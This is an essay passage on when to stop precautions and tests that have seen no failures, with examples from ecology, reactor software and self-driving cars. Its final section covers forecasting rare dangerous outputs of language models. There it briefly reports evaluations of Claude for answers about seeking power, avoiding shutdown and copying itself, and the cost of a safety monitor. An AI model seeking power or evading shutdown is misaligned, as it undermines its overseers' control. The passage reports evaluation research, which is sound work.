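Ecologists have worked out stopping rules for real programmes, including searches for an invasive plant that may already be gone. The customary wait of three to five years without a sighting takes no account of what a mistake would cost. In 2006 Regan, McCarthy and colleagues, in *Optimal eradication*, proposed stopping when the expected costs of looking outweigh the expected benefits. The number of clean surveys to wait for is the one that minimises

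cost of searching + probability that the plant is still there × cost of a false declaration.

The probability comes from the same calculation as the confidence in absence on a baited island. Suppose there is an even chance that the treatment has killed every plant. A yearly survey costs 10,000 dollars and has a 50 percent chance of finding the weed if any is left. If managers declare success too early, the weed spreads and costs 1 million dollars.

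| Clean surveys | Chance that the weed remains | Cost of searching | Expected cost of a false declaration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | $20,000 | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| 3 | 11% | $30,000 | $111,000 | $141,000 |
| 5 | 3.0% | $50,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| 6 | 1.5% | $60,000 | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| 7 | 0.8% | $70,000 | $8,000 | $78,000 |
| 10 | 0.1% | $100,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

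Six surveys are best here. Stopping after three would cost nearly twice as much on average, while stopping after seven would cost very little extra, so it is safer to wait slightly too long than to stop too soon. If a false declaration cost $10 million, the best number would rise only to nine, because each clean survey roughly halves the remaining probability. If it cost $100,000, two would be enough.

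By the same calculation, the customary wait of three to five years is right for these surveys if a false declaration costs between about 112,500 and 670,000 dollars. Managers who instead demand 95 percent confidence would stop after five clean surveys, and those who demand 99 percent would stop after seven. Each standard suits a particular ratio of costs, which the people who adopt it rarely state.

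The main practical difficulty is estimating the cost of a false declaration. Ramsey and colleagues point out that this includes the cost of repeating the eradication, which managers can estimate, but also damage to their reputation and the loss of native species, which they often can't. Many managers respond by trying to make a false declaration as unlikely as possible. A newer version of the rule, developed for tuberculosis in New Zealand's wildlife, considers the variability of the costs as well as their average, and lets managers specify how averse they are to risk. This makes their caution explicit, but someone still has to choose the level of risk aversion.

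Regan and colleagues' rule also requires estimates of how easily people detect the plant and how long it persists. Seeds can lie undetected in the soil for years, so several clean surveys in a row may all miss the same seeds. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* (Rout, Salomon and McCarthy, 2009) avoids these estimates by using the pattern of past sightings. That is useful for a weed that people used to see often, but not for a safeguard that has never been triggered, which has no such pattern.

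### Protecting tigers that may be gone

*When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species* (Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues, 2008) added surveying as a third option besides protecting a species and giving up on it. The paper studies Sumatran tigers in a national park where rangers can patrol against poachers. Tigers are so hard to see that the patrols may be protecting a forest with none left. Each year the managers can pay for patrols, pay for a survey with camera traps, or do neither.

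The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, which finds the best sequence of actions when the true state of a system is hidden. Its state here is whether the tigers are still there, and the managers replace that unknown with a probability, which they update by Bayes' rule every year. Chadès, Pascal and colleagues (2021), in *A primer on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs)*, give the numbers:

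| Action | Yearly cost | Chance that the tigers die out that year | Chance of detecting them if they survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | $18,784 | 5.8% | 1% |
| Survey | $10,840 | 10% | 78% |
| Neither | 0 | 10% | 1% |

The calculation assumes that a surviving tiger population is worth $175,133 a year, that an extinct population cannot recover, and that future money is discounted by 5 percent a year. It also assumes that nobody reports a tiger that isn't there.

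Solving the model with these numbers gives a simple plan. After a confirmed sighting, the managers should patrol for ten years. If nobody sees a tiger in that time, they should survey for up to two years, and if the surveys find nothing, they should give up. After any new sighting, they should start the ten years of patrols again. This plan has an expected value of about $1.405 million, which matches the value the primer reports for the best policy.

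The probability that tigers remain falls to 53 percent over the ten years of patrols, then to 17 percent after one survey finds none and 4 percent after a second. Patrolling is best above about 57 percent, and giving up is best below about 9 percent. The probability falls during the patrols mainly because poachers have had ten years to kill the remaining tigers. It would have fallen to 55 percent even if the rangers had not looked for tigers. Patrols almost never see a tiger even when some remain, so a single survey is far more informative than ten years without a sighting.

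In the model, surveys are worth paying for because they inform the next decision. A detection would show that the patrols are worth resuming, and a survey that found no tigers would free the money for another forest. Surveys do nothing to protect tigers, and the risk of extinction is nearly twice as high in a year with a survey and no patrols as in a year with patrols. In a news release from the University of Queensland (2008), McDonald-Madden said that the surprise was how long managers should go on protecting a species that nobody has seen. Chadès gave a rougher rule in the same release, saying that managers should probably give up on a site after seven or more years without finding the species. The twelve years here depend on the costs and risks in the table.

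When to stop also depends on what else the money could do. *Allocating conservation resources between areas where persistence of a species is uncertain* (McDonald-Madden, Chadès and colleagues, 2011) presents a later model that divides a fixed yearly budget between two tiger populations. With the full budget of $47,723, managers should at least keep surveying a population until the chance that it still exists drops below 0.5 percent. With a third less money, they should patrol both populations only if they have seen tigers in both within the past seven years, and they should stop patrolling one when the chance that it still exists falls below 10 percent. The smaller budget can't pay for effective patrols in both places, so protecting a forest that is probably empty leaves tigers elsewhere at greater risk.

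McDonald-Madden and colleagues also simulated managers who treat a population as extinct whenever a year passes without a sighting, much as someone might cancel a safeguard because nothing happened last year. For species that are very hard to detect, these managers did up to 90 percent worse than those who allowed for missed animals. The model ends after 20 years, and a survey in the final year is never worth its cost because it can no longer influence any decision.

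### Losses too large for any record

When the loss is large enough, the formula for t* gives a wait longer than a human lifetime. If a trigger would cost 50 billion dollars, the wait is about 40,000 years. An analyst can raise the assumed loss immediately, but it takes centuries without a trigger to lower the estimated rate.

The problem is worse when losses vary and the largest have no obvious limit. Suppose every accident costs at least 1 million dollars, and the chance that it costs more than some amount halves whenever that amount doubles. Accidents of 1 to 2 million add as much to the average as those of 1 to 2 billion, because the larger ones are a thousand times rarer and a thousand times more costly. If the analyst caps the loss at 1 billion dollars, the average is 7.9 million. With a cap of 1 trillion it is 14.8 million, and without a cap it is infinite. If the chance halves only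 when the amount quadruples, the same two caps give averages of 62 million and 2 billion. The decision then depends on the cap, which nobody has observed. A record of ordinary accidents helps little, since most of the average comes from accidents larger than any in the record.

One reply is that money is limited, so a measure can pass the one-period test and still be a poor use of funds if something else would avert more. At the site with a loss of 500 million dollars, t* is 380 years. But if the same 1 million a year would avert 5 million in expected losses at another plant, the safeguard should go as soon as it averts less than 5 million, which happens after 60 quiet years. The formula is the same, with the value of the best alternative use in place of the annual cost. This works well when both uses prevent ordinary accidents. When the alternative also guards against an enormous and very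 rare loss, the estimates of both benefits are guesses with the same uncertainty.

Owners who pay for many rarely triggered measures can also test their estimates of the trigger rates together. Suppose a company spends 1 million dollars a year on each of 100 safeguards against separate catastrophes. Each catastrophe would cost 500 million dollars, and its safeguard would avert 80 percent of that loss. A safeguard then breaks even if it is triggered once in 400 years, and no single safeguard's record could show that its rate is lower. But if none of the 100 has been triggered in 12 years, the rule of three puts their combined rate below 0.25 a year. Even at 0.25, they would avert only 100 million dollars a year, which is what they cost. The company's estimates were therefore probably too high on average, and the programme as a whole is probably not worth its price. The record can't show which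 safeguards to drop, and it is useless if nobody would have noticed the triggers or if the safeguards deterred them.

Some philosophers and economists would limit the loss that counts. If utility is bounded, then beyond some point a larger disaster counts as hardly any worse, and t* becomes finite. A private company does face such a bound, because it can't lose more than it owns. If the site's owner is worth 100 million dollars and the safeguard stops 80 percent of triggers outright, it stops being worth its cost to the owner after 60 years without a trigger, even if a trigger would do 500 million in damage. The other 400 million falls on neighbours and taxpayers, who would want the safeguard kept. A bound is harder to defend for society as a whole, because it implies that once a disaster is bad enough, it makes little difference whether twice as many people die.

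British safety law instead requires employers to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If an inspector treats a cost of up to three times the benefit as acceptable, the site's wait before stopping rises from 20 years to 100, and at ten times it rises to 380. The test makes stopping harder, which may be right when the people at risk are not the people who pay. It limits what anyone can demand only if the expected loss is finite.

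A large loss also doesn't help a measure that fails to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied this to the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone. Jones values a life at about 10 million dollars, the figure that US agencies use, and gives no weight to future generations. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and spending beforehand can remove part of it. The best level of spending is zero if

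share removed by one year's GDP × years available × value of the removable risk < 1.

The share removed is the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a full year's output on the problem. Jones measures the value of the removable risk in years of output per person. The main example assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction, half of it removable, so the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of output. If spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the best level would be zero, even though everyone would still die if the risk came true.

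Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the simulations. In those cases, the risk was negligible or the efforts to reduce it would not work (Gilson 2026). When Jones raised the maximum risk from 2 to 10 percent, the share of zeros fell to 12.8 percent.

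These shares depend on the ranges that Jones chose, so they are not the probability that spending on AI safety is useless. Society has to choose one level of spending without knowing which simulation is closest to the truth. The benefits in the cases where spending works can justify it even if it is wasted in the others, so the chance of being in the unlucky third is not a reason to hold back. Evidence about effectiveness is therefore very valuable. Going without an extinction will never settle whether the spending should stop, but research could show that a particular safeguard does nothing, and then the money should go to one that works.

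## When has a test without failures run long enough?

A test that can't change a decision is worthless, like the physician's test for the foot infection. Decision analysts define a test's "value of information" as how much better an owner can expect to do by choosing after the result instead of before it.

### A test that has never failed anything

Suppose the industrial site pays 10,000 dollars to test each new controller for its safeguard before installing it. All 50 controllers tested so far have passed, and the finance director wants to drop the test. The supplier would immediately replace any controller that failed. If the site installed a defective controller untested, the safeguard would be out of action for a year, until the next trial run revealed the fault. At the 3.5 percent trigger rate the engineers estimated after ten quiet years, the expected loss for that year would be 1.4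 million dollars.

The chance that the next controller is defective is 1 in 52 under Laplace's rule. The test is therefore worth about 27,000 dollars, nearly three times its price, even though no controller has failed it yet. Its value would fall to 10,000 dollars after 138 passes, or after 69 with the Jeffreys prior.

Now suppose the supplier needs a year to deliver a replacement, and the site would have to install the controller whatever the test showed. The chance of a defect is still 1 in 52, but the test is worth nothing. Buying a spare controller would make the test useful again, because the site could then install the spare if the first controller failed.

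The same reasoning sets the length of testing for a single system. Suppose the site buys new software for the safeguard and estimates a 10 percent chance that it has a serious fault, which would cost 2 million dollars if missed. A round of testing costs 50,000 dollars and finds such a fault 80 percent of the time. The first round is worth 0.10 × 0.80 × 2 million, or 160,000 dollars. If the software passes, the chance of a fault drops to 2.2 percent and a second round would be worth only 35,000 dollars, so the site should stop after one clean round. If the fault would cost 20 million dollars, it should stop after three. Both answers assume that a fault missed in one round is no more likely to be missed in the next, as with repeated searches for rats.

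Some tests also injure people, such as road tests of self-driving cars, and the more dangerous the car, the more people they will injure. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) models a manufacturer that receives a reward for reaching 95 percent confidence in its car's safety and incurs a penalty for each hazardous event during testing. If the car's record is worse than the standard and only one round of testing remains, the manufacturer should stop unless the reward is at least 1,800 times the penalty. With several rounds left, it can make sense to continue despite a bad record, for instance if the record is short or the engineers expect to improve the car. But the model doesn't reward the manufacturer for finding out that the car is unsafe, which may be the most valuable result for everyone else.

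### Starting again after a failure

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) studies a test of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility wanted to show that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The utility's simulator could produce realistic demands, such as pipe breaks of different sizes. By the formula for zero counts, 4,603 demands without a failure give 99 percent confidence that the software meets this target.

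Good software can easily fail this test. If its true probability of failure is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, it still has a 37 percent chance of failing at least once in 4,603 demands. The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so programmers would have to repair it, and someone would have to decide how much more testing it needed.

One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This gives the software no credit for the demands it handled before the failure, but it also ignores the failure itself, which is evidence that the software is poor. If the repairs achieved nothing, software that fails once in 1,000 demands would still pass one attempt in 100, so an owner who kept repeating the test would eventually succeed.

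Littlewood and Wright instead count every demand and every failure since testing began. They start from a flat prior, which requires one fewer demand than the classical formula. The table gives the total number of demands required under two versions of their rule.

| Failures so far | For 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001 | For a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands |
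|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the first version, if the software fails on demand 1,200, the repaired software must handle 6,635 − 1,200 = 5,435 more without a failure. (The paper misprints this as 5,335.) If it fails again 2,500 demands later, it must handle another 4,702.

If the software fails on demand 2,033, exactly 4,602 demands remain, the same as if the test were restarted. Restarting is too lenient if the failure comes earlier and stricter than this version requires if it comes later. For example, software that fails on demand 4,602 needs only 2,033 more demands.

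It seems odd that a failure could shorten the next test, and Littlewood and Wright prefer the second version, in which it never does. Even if the first failure comes on demand 4,602, the software must then handle another 4,627 without failing. The versions differ because the chance of surviving the next 46 demands depends almost entirely on the posterior mean, which here is (failures + 1) / (demands + 2). After one failure, it takes about twice as many demands in total to bring that mean down to the same level. Under the first version, software that passes with one failure has an expected failure probability 39 percent higher than software that passes with none. The one-period test depends on that mean, so the second version is also the better guide for that test.

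Both versions assume that repairs leave the failure probability unchanged. If a repair works, this assumption is pessimistic, though perhaps only slightly, since the fault it removed may have been small. But a repair can also introduce a worse fault, which would make the assumption optimistic. Littlewood and Wright admit that their model leaves this possibility out.

Owners can adjust some systems until they pass, instead of repairing them. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for software that estimates customers' ages at shop checkouts. The tester sets the age threshold just above the highest estimate for any minor in the test, so the software always passes. If the test sample is random, the usual confidence statement still holds. With 60 minors, the chance that the chosen threshold would miss more than 5 percent of minors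 in general is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. But raising the threshold also means checking more adults. In simulated tests with 60, 600 and 1,500 minors, staff would have had to check 18, 29 and 23 percent of customers aged 18 to 50, respectively. The figure is highest for the 600-minor test because the software's estimate for one minor was unusually high.

### Requirements that testing cannot reach

One failure in 1,000 demands was acceptable for the reactor because it had a second, simpler shutdown system that used no software. Civil aviation has a far stricter limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years.

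*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why testing alone can't establish that a system has even odds of running a billion hours without a failure. As in the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, t hours without a failure give even odds of another t hours without one, so engineers would have to watch the system for a billion hours, or 114,000 years. A strong prior shortens the wait, but to get from 1,000 hours of testing to even odds of a million hours without a failure, engineers essentially have to believe in those odds before they start.

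Finding and repairing faults has diminishing returns too. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command system in which, between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose by a factor of 11.7 but the average time to the next failure rose only by a factor of 3.6. Testing finds the large faults early, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

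A company could instead cite the record of its development method. But even if the method has produced ten reliable systems in a row, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will fall short.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114. They note that testing can be faster if a system receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If an input arrives once a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to about 16 months. This doesn't apply to flight controls, which handle at least ten inputs a second.

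Rarely triggered safeguards can often be tested for long enough. At one trigger in 40 years, the reactor's 4,603 simulated demands would correspond to 184,000 years of service. The required reliability may also be modest. Fourteen simulated demands without a failure are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a safeguard works on at least 80 percent of demands. The simulator has to be realistic, and it won't reveal parts that seize up after years of standing idle. Still, testing can establish a safeguard's effectiveness far more easily than waiting can establish its trigger rate. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard in such a case may miss ways to reduce risk.

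*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive 275 million miles. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars did kill people at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

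On a mailing list in December 2025, the software engineer Derek Jones called the 400 years silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14. Lorenzo Strigini replied that the calculation was about proving safety before letting a car onto the roads in large numbers. Strigini is right about the purpose, but in practice the evidence comes as in Jones's example, after release and at the public's risk. In the same exchange, Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, raised the harder objection that every change to a line of code or a parameter invalidates the earlier miles as evidence, and that complex systems change constantly.

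Waymo's robotaxis have now come close to RAND's distance. They had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Whether that counts as a failure of the robotaxi is debatable. If it does, supporting the same claim takes about 435 million miles.

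Less severe crashes are common enough to measure. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and Clubic notes that insurer-funded researchers found 81 percent fewer on a smaller set of miles. But Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the president of the researchers' institute warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Fewer injuries also may not mean proportionally fewer deaths, because the ratio between the two may differ from that of human drivers.

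### Allowing for the chance that a safety claim is wrong

Since testing can't establish very low failure rates, regulators rely heavily on design reviews and other analysis. Those can be wrong, as the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), propose including that doubt in the estimate. Suppose engineers claim that a system fails with probability at most qL per demand. They are confident in the claim with probability pL, and if it is wrong, the failure probability could be as high as qH. The chance of an accident on the next demand is then at most

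pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH.

Suppose we are 99 percent confident that a system fails no more than once in a billion demands, and that at worst it would fail once in 1,000. The bound on its failure probability is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times worse than the claim. Nearly all of that bound comes from the 1 percent chance that the claim is wrong, so more confidence in the existing claim would reduce it, while claiming an even lower failure rate would hardly change it.

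Accident-free operation lowers the bound by ruling out the worst possibilities. After n demands without an accident, a failure probability far above 1/n is hard to believe, while one far below 1/n adds little risk. The worst case is therefore close to 1/n, and the bound is roughly

qL + (1 − pL) / (2.7 × pL × n).

In an example from Bishop and colleagues, engineers who are 80 percent confident in a failure probability of 0.00001 need about 1,000 accident-free demands to support a bound of 0.0001. By the same calculation, engineers who were 99 percent confident would need only about 40, so better evidence before operation can greatly shorten the wait.

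This is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit. They don't have to specify a complete prior, whose shape strongly affects the result when failures are few. The analyst then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this to RAND's problem. They imagined a company that aims to make cars 100 times safer than human drivers and wants to show with 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If the company is 90 percent sure before testing that it has met its goal, it needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. If it is only 10 percent sure, it needs 476 million.

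In the least favourable prior, cars that miss the goal are only just worse than human drivers. A company has to raise the odds that its cars meet the goal to 19 to one. The evidence must multiply the odds by 2.1 if they start at nine to one, and by 171 if they start at one to nine. Each mile without a death multiplies the odds by the same factor, only slightly above one, so a company that starts at one to nine has to drive almost seven times as far as one that starts at nine to one.

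The method also gives a partial answer to Chambers. Miles driven before a software update still count, but only as far as the company can show that the update did not make its cars less safe. Suppose the company releases new software after driving its 69 million miles. If it is certain that the update is no less safe, it needs no more miles. If it is 99 percent sure, it needs another 19 million, and if it is 80 percent sure, it needs 170 million.

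The least favourable, or most cautious, prior depends on the question. The one for a 95 percent limit differs from the one for the expected number of deaths, and Zhao and colleagues warn that an analyst who uses the first to estimate deaths will get an answer that is too optimistic.

### Sequential tests

During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald worked out for the US military how to stop a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. His method, called a sequential test, compares two hypotheses after every observation. For the reactor software, these could be an acceptable failure probability of 0.0001 and an unacceptable one of 0.001.

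Good software handles a demand with probability 0.9999 and bad software with probability 0.999, so a handled demand is slightly more likely if the software is good. A failure is ten times as likely if the software is bad. The tester multiplies these likelihood ratios together as the demands come in. The tester passes the software once its record is 100 times as likely if the software is good, and rejects it once the record is 20 times as likely if the software is bad. The chance of passing bad software is then at most 1 percent, and that of rejecting good software is at most 5 percent.

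With no failures, the software passes after 5,115 demands. Each failure adds about 2,560 demands, and the software fails at once if two failures occur within about the first 1,800. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer demands on average to reach a decision, whichever hypothesis is true. The reactor's regulator could not use the test in this form because it can pass software with known faults, but it suits mass-produced parts, where an occasional random failure is acceptable.

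### Does it matter why the tester stopped?

Two engineers each run 300 demands and see one failure, on the last demand. The first had planned to run exactly 300 demands, and the second had planned to continue until the first failure. Their results are identical, but the standard 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is 1.6 percent for the first engineer and 1.0 percent for the second.

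Supporters of the likelihood principle consider this absurd. They hold that, in judging a hypothesis, all that matters about the data is how probable the hypothesis made them. Switching from one plan to the other multiplies that probability by the same factor for every failure rate, so the factor cancels when two rates are compared. Bayesian estimates follow the principle, so if both engineers start with the same prior, they should end up with the same beliefs about the failure rate.

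Those who put error control first reply that a test is a procedure whose users need to know how often it gives the wrong result. Testers who can look at the data after every demand and stop whenever the result suits them will pass bad systems more often than the stated confidence suggests.

Under Littlewood and Wright's first rule, software with a constant failure probability of exactly 0.001 has a 1 percent chance of passing with no failures. If its owner continues testing after each failure until the software passes or fails a fourth time, its chance of passing is about 2.4 percent. With four fresh attempts at the original test, its chance of passing at least once is 3.9 percent.

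Both sides should reject fresh attempts after a failure, because restarting discards the demands before each failure. The likelihood principle allows a tester to stop at any time, but not to leave out part of the record. Otherwise, the right method depends on who is deciding. The site needs the best estimate for one safeguard, so it should use the posterior, regardless of why the tester stopped. A regulator who sets one rule for hundreds of suppliers, some of them eager to pass, has good reason to limit how often the rule gives the wrong result.

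*Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) develops a theory of e-values, which it explains as winnings from a bet. A tester stakes one dollar against the hypothesis that the software is bad, at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. If the stake grows to 100 dollars, either the hypothesis is false or something with a probability of at most 1 percent has happened. The tester can look at the results before deciding whether to reinvest the winnings in another test. The 1 percent limit still holds, because choosing when to stop can't create an expected profit if none of the bets has one.

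Wald's ratio, which is also the Bayes factor that Bayes' rule uses to update the odds, is such a bet. Each handled demand raises the stake by 0.09 percent, and each failure cuts it by nine tenths. The guarantee holds for every failure probability of 0.001 or more, and the tester may check the total after every demand and go on as long as the money lasts. With this freedom, the test needs 5,115 demands without a failure instead of 4,603, or 11 percent more, which is worthwhile for anyone who can't promise to stick to a plan. The test doesn't solve the problem of bad repairs, because winnings from a good version could let a worse one pass.

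### Faults that nobody has found

In 1988 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows asked when a company should stop testing a program for faults and release it. Their rule compares the cost of further testing with the saving from the faults it would probably find.

Suppose every fault has the same constant chance of coming to light, μ per week. After t weeks, testers have found a share 1 − e^(−μt) of all faults on average. If they have found K, the number remaining is about K / (e^(μt) − 1). Each fault they find before release saves c dollars, and testing costs f dollars a week, so they should stop when

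c × μ × K / (e^(μt) − 1) ≤ f.

With μ at 0.1, a saving of 50,000 dollars per fault and a weekly testing cost of 20,000 dollars, a team that has found 40 faults should stop after 24 weeks. About four faults then remain. Testers would find about 0.4 of them in the next week, saving about 20,000 dollars, the same as the cost of that week's testing.

Under this rule, testers who have found nothing should stop immediately, because the estimated number of remaining faults is zero. Using a prior prevents this, as it does for a trigger rate. If the prior has a mean of ten faults and a gamma shape of 1, and an escaped fault would cost $5 million, the team should test for about 32 weeks without finding a fault before stopping.

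The assumption that all faults are equally easy to find is less realistic. If a third of them appear once in 5,000 years, as in Littlewood and Strigini's example, the formula will undercount them. Morton and colleagues describe another stopping rule, by Chávez, that also accounts for lost market position and dissatisfied customers. In *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, Schneidewind (1997) combined stopping rules with reliability predictions and risk analysis for the Space Shuttle's flight software.

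Good–Turing estimation does not need equally visible faults. Alan Turing devised it for wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next observation is of a kind nobody has seen before is about

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations.

If 10,000 random inputs have revealed 12 different faults, five of them only once, the chance that the next input reveals a new fault is about 0.05 percent. This is because five of the 10,000 inputs would each have revealed a new fault if they had been run after all the others. Testers can count how often each fault recurs only if they leave the faults in place or keep running the old version alongside the repaired one. If they repair each fault as soon as it appears, every fault will have appeared only once and the estimate will be too high.

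With no failures, Good–Turing gives an estimate of zero, which is no better than the observed frequency. But testers can apply it to things they do observe, such as the paths that inputs take through the program. If a million inputs have produced no failure and only 20 of them took a path that no other input took, the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 1 in 50,000. Another million inputs from the same source would add at most about 20 new paths. The program may still be unsafe, because an old path can fail with new values, but the testers would probably learn more by changing the source of the inputs.

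## How well can low failure rates in AI systems be estimated?

A language model is an AI system that answers written queries. Some of its answers may be dangerous, such as instructions for making poison gas. Before release, developers typically test a model on a few hundred to a few thousand queries. After release, models process billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

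If a company runs 3,000 test queries and gets no dangerous answers, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. At a billion queries a day, that rate would mean a million dangerous answers a day. Lowering the bound to one dangerous answer a day would take 3 billion tests without a failure, as many queries as customers send in three days.

This gap matters to anyone deciding whether to keep paying for a safeguard. Suppose the company spends 80,000 dollars a day on a monitor that stops 80 percent of dangerous answers, and each one it misses costs 1,000 dollars. The monitor breaks even at 100 dangerous answers a day, or 1 in 10 million queries. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the monitor prevents 8 million dollars in losses a day, and if it is 1 in a billion, the monitor prevents 800 dollars. Running 3,000 tests would barely help distinguish these two rates,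 because the chance that all of them come back clean is 97 percent at the higher rate and almost 100 percent at the lower one.

Repeating the same prompts does little to improve estimates of how often a model fails on other prompts. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), researchers gave each model 90 prompts 100 times each, collecting 9,000 answers per model. If none of those answers were failures, the model's average failure rate on those 90 prompts would probably be below 1 in 3,000. But 90 prompts are a small sample of what people might ask, so up to 3.3 percent of similar prompts could still fail every time. The researchers also note that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in their expected number of failures in use.

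### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may lead to a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers. If the dangerous answer is one specific sentence, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Even if no test query has produced a dangerous answer, the elicitation probabilities show how likely each query was to produce one.

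The forecast has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, where the share is the fraction of test queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score there, −(ln n + b)/a, is the forecast for the most dangerous of n queries. (The paper misprints the sign of b.)
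5. Convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the line in step 3 approximately straight.

Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, the tenth most dangerous has one of 1 in a million, and those between them lie on the line. The highest probability is then forecast to rise to its square root with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, reaching 3 percent in a deployment of 10,000 queries and 18 percent in one of 100,000. If the company had sampled one answer to each test query, it would have had about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing a dangerous answer, whereas the chance of at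 least one in the deployment of 100,000 queries is about 74 percent.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on several 2024 versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. For misuse, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For misaligned actions, they gave the model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

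Researchers used 100 to 1,000 misuse queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of those errors concerned probabilities too small to matter. The method, which uses only the top ten queries, underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

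These forecasts cover deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test, but a billion queries is six orders of magnitude more than 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far but haven't checked, because checking would require millions to billions of queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, which a developer can't do before knowing what people will ask.

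### Why the forecast usually errs high, and when it errs low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast is too high on average for nearly any settings a developer would choose, even when the scores follow the straight line exactly as assumed. One reason is that step 4 divides by the slope of the line. If chance makes the slope 20 percent too shallow, the extrapolation grows by 25 percent, but if the slope is 20 percent too steep, the extrapolation shrinks by only 17 percent. These errors don't cancel, and a similar problem affects Croston's method for spare parts.

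The size of the upward bias also depends on the shape of the tail. The bias is larger if very high scores are rarer than a straight line implies, and smaller if they are more common. Overestimating is usually the safer mistake, though it can lead a company to keep paying for a monitor it doesn't need.

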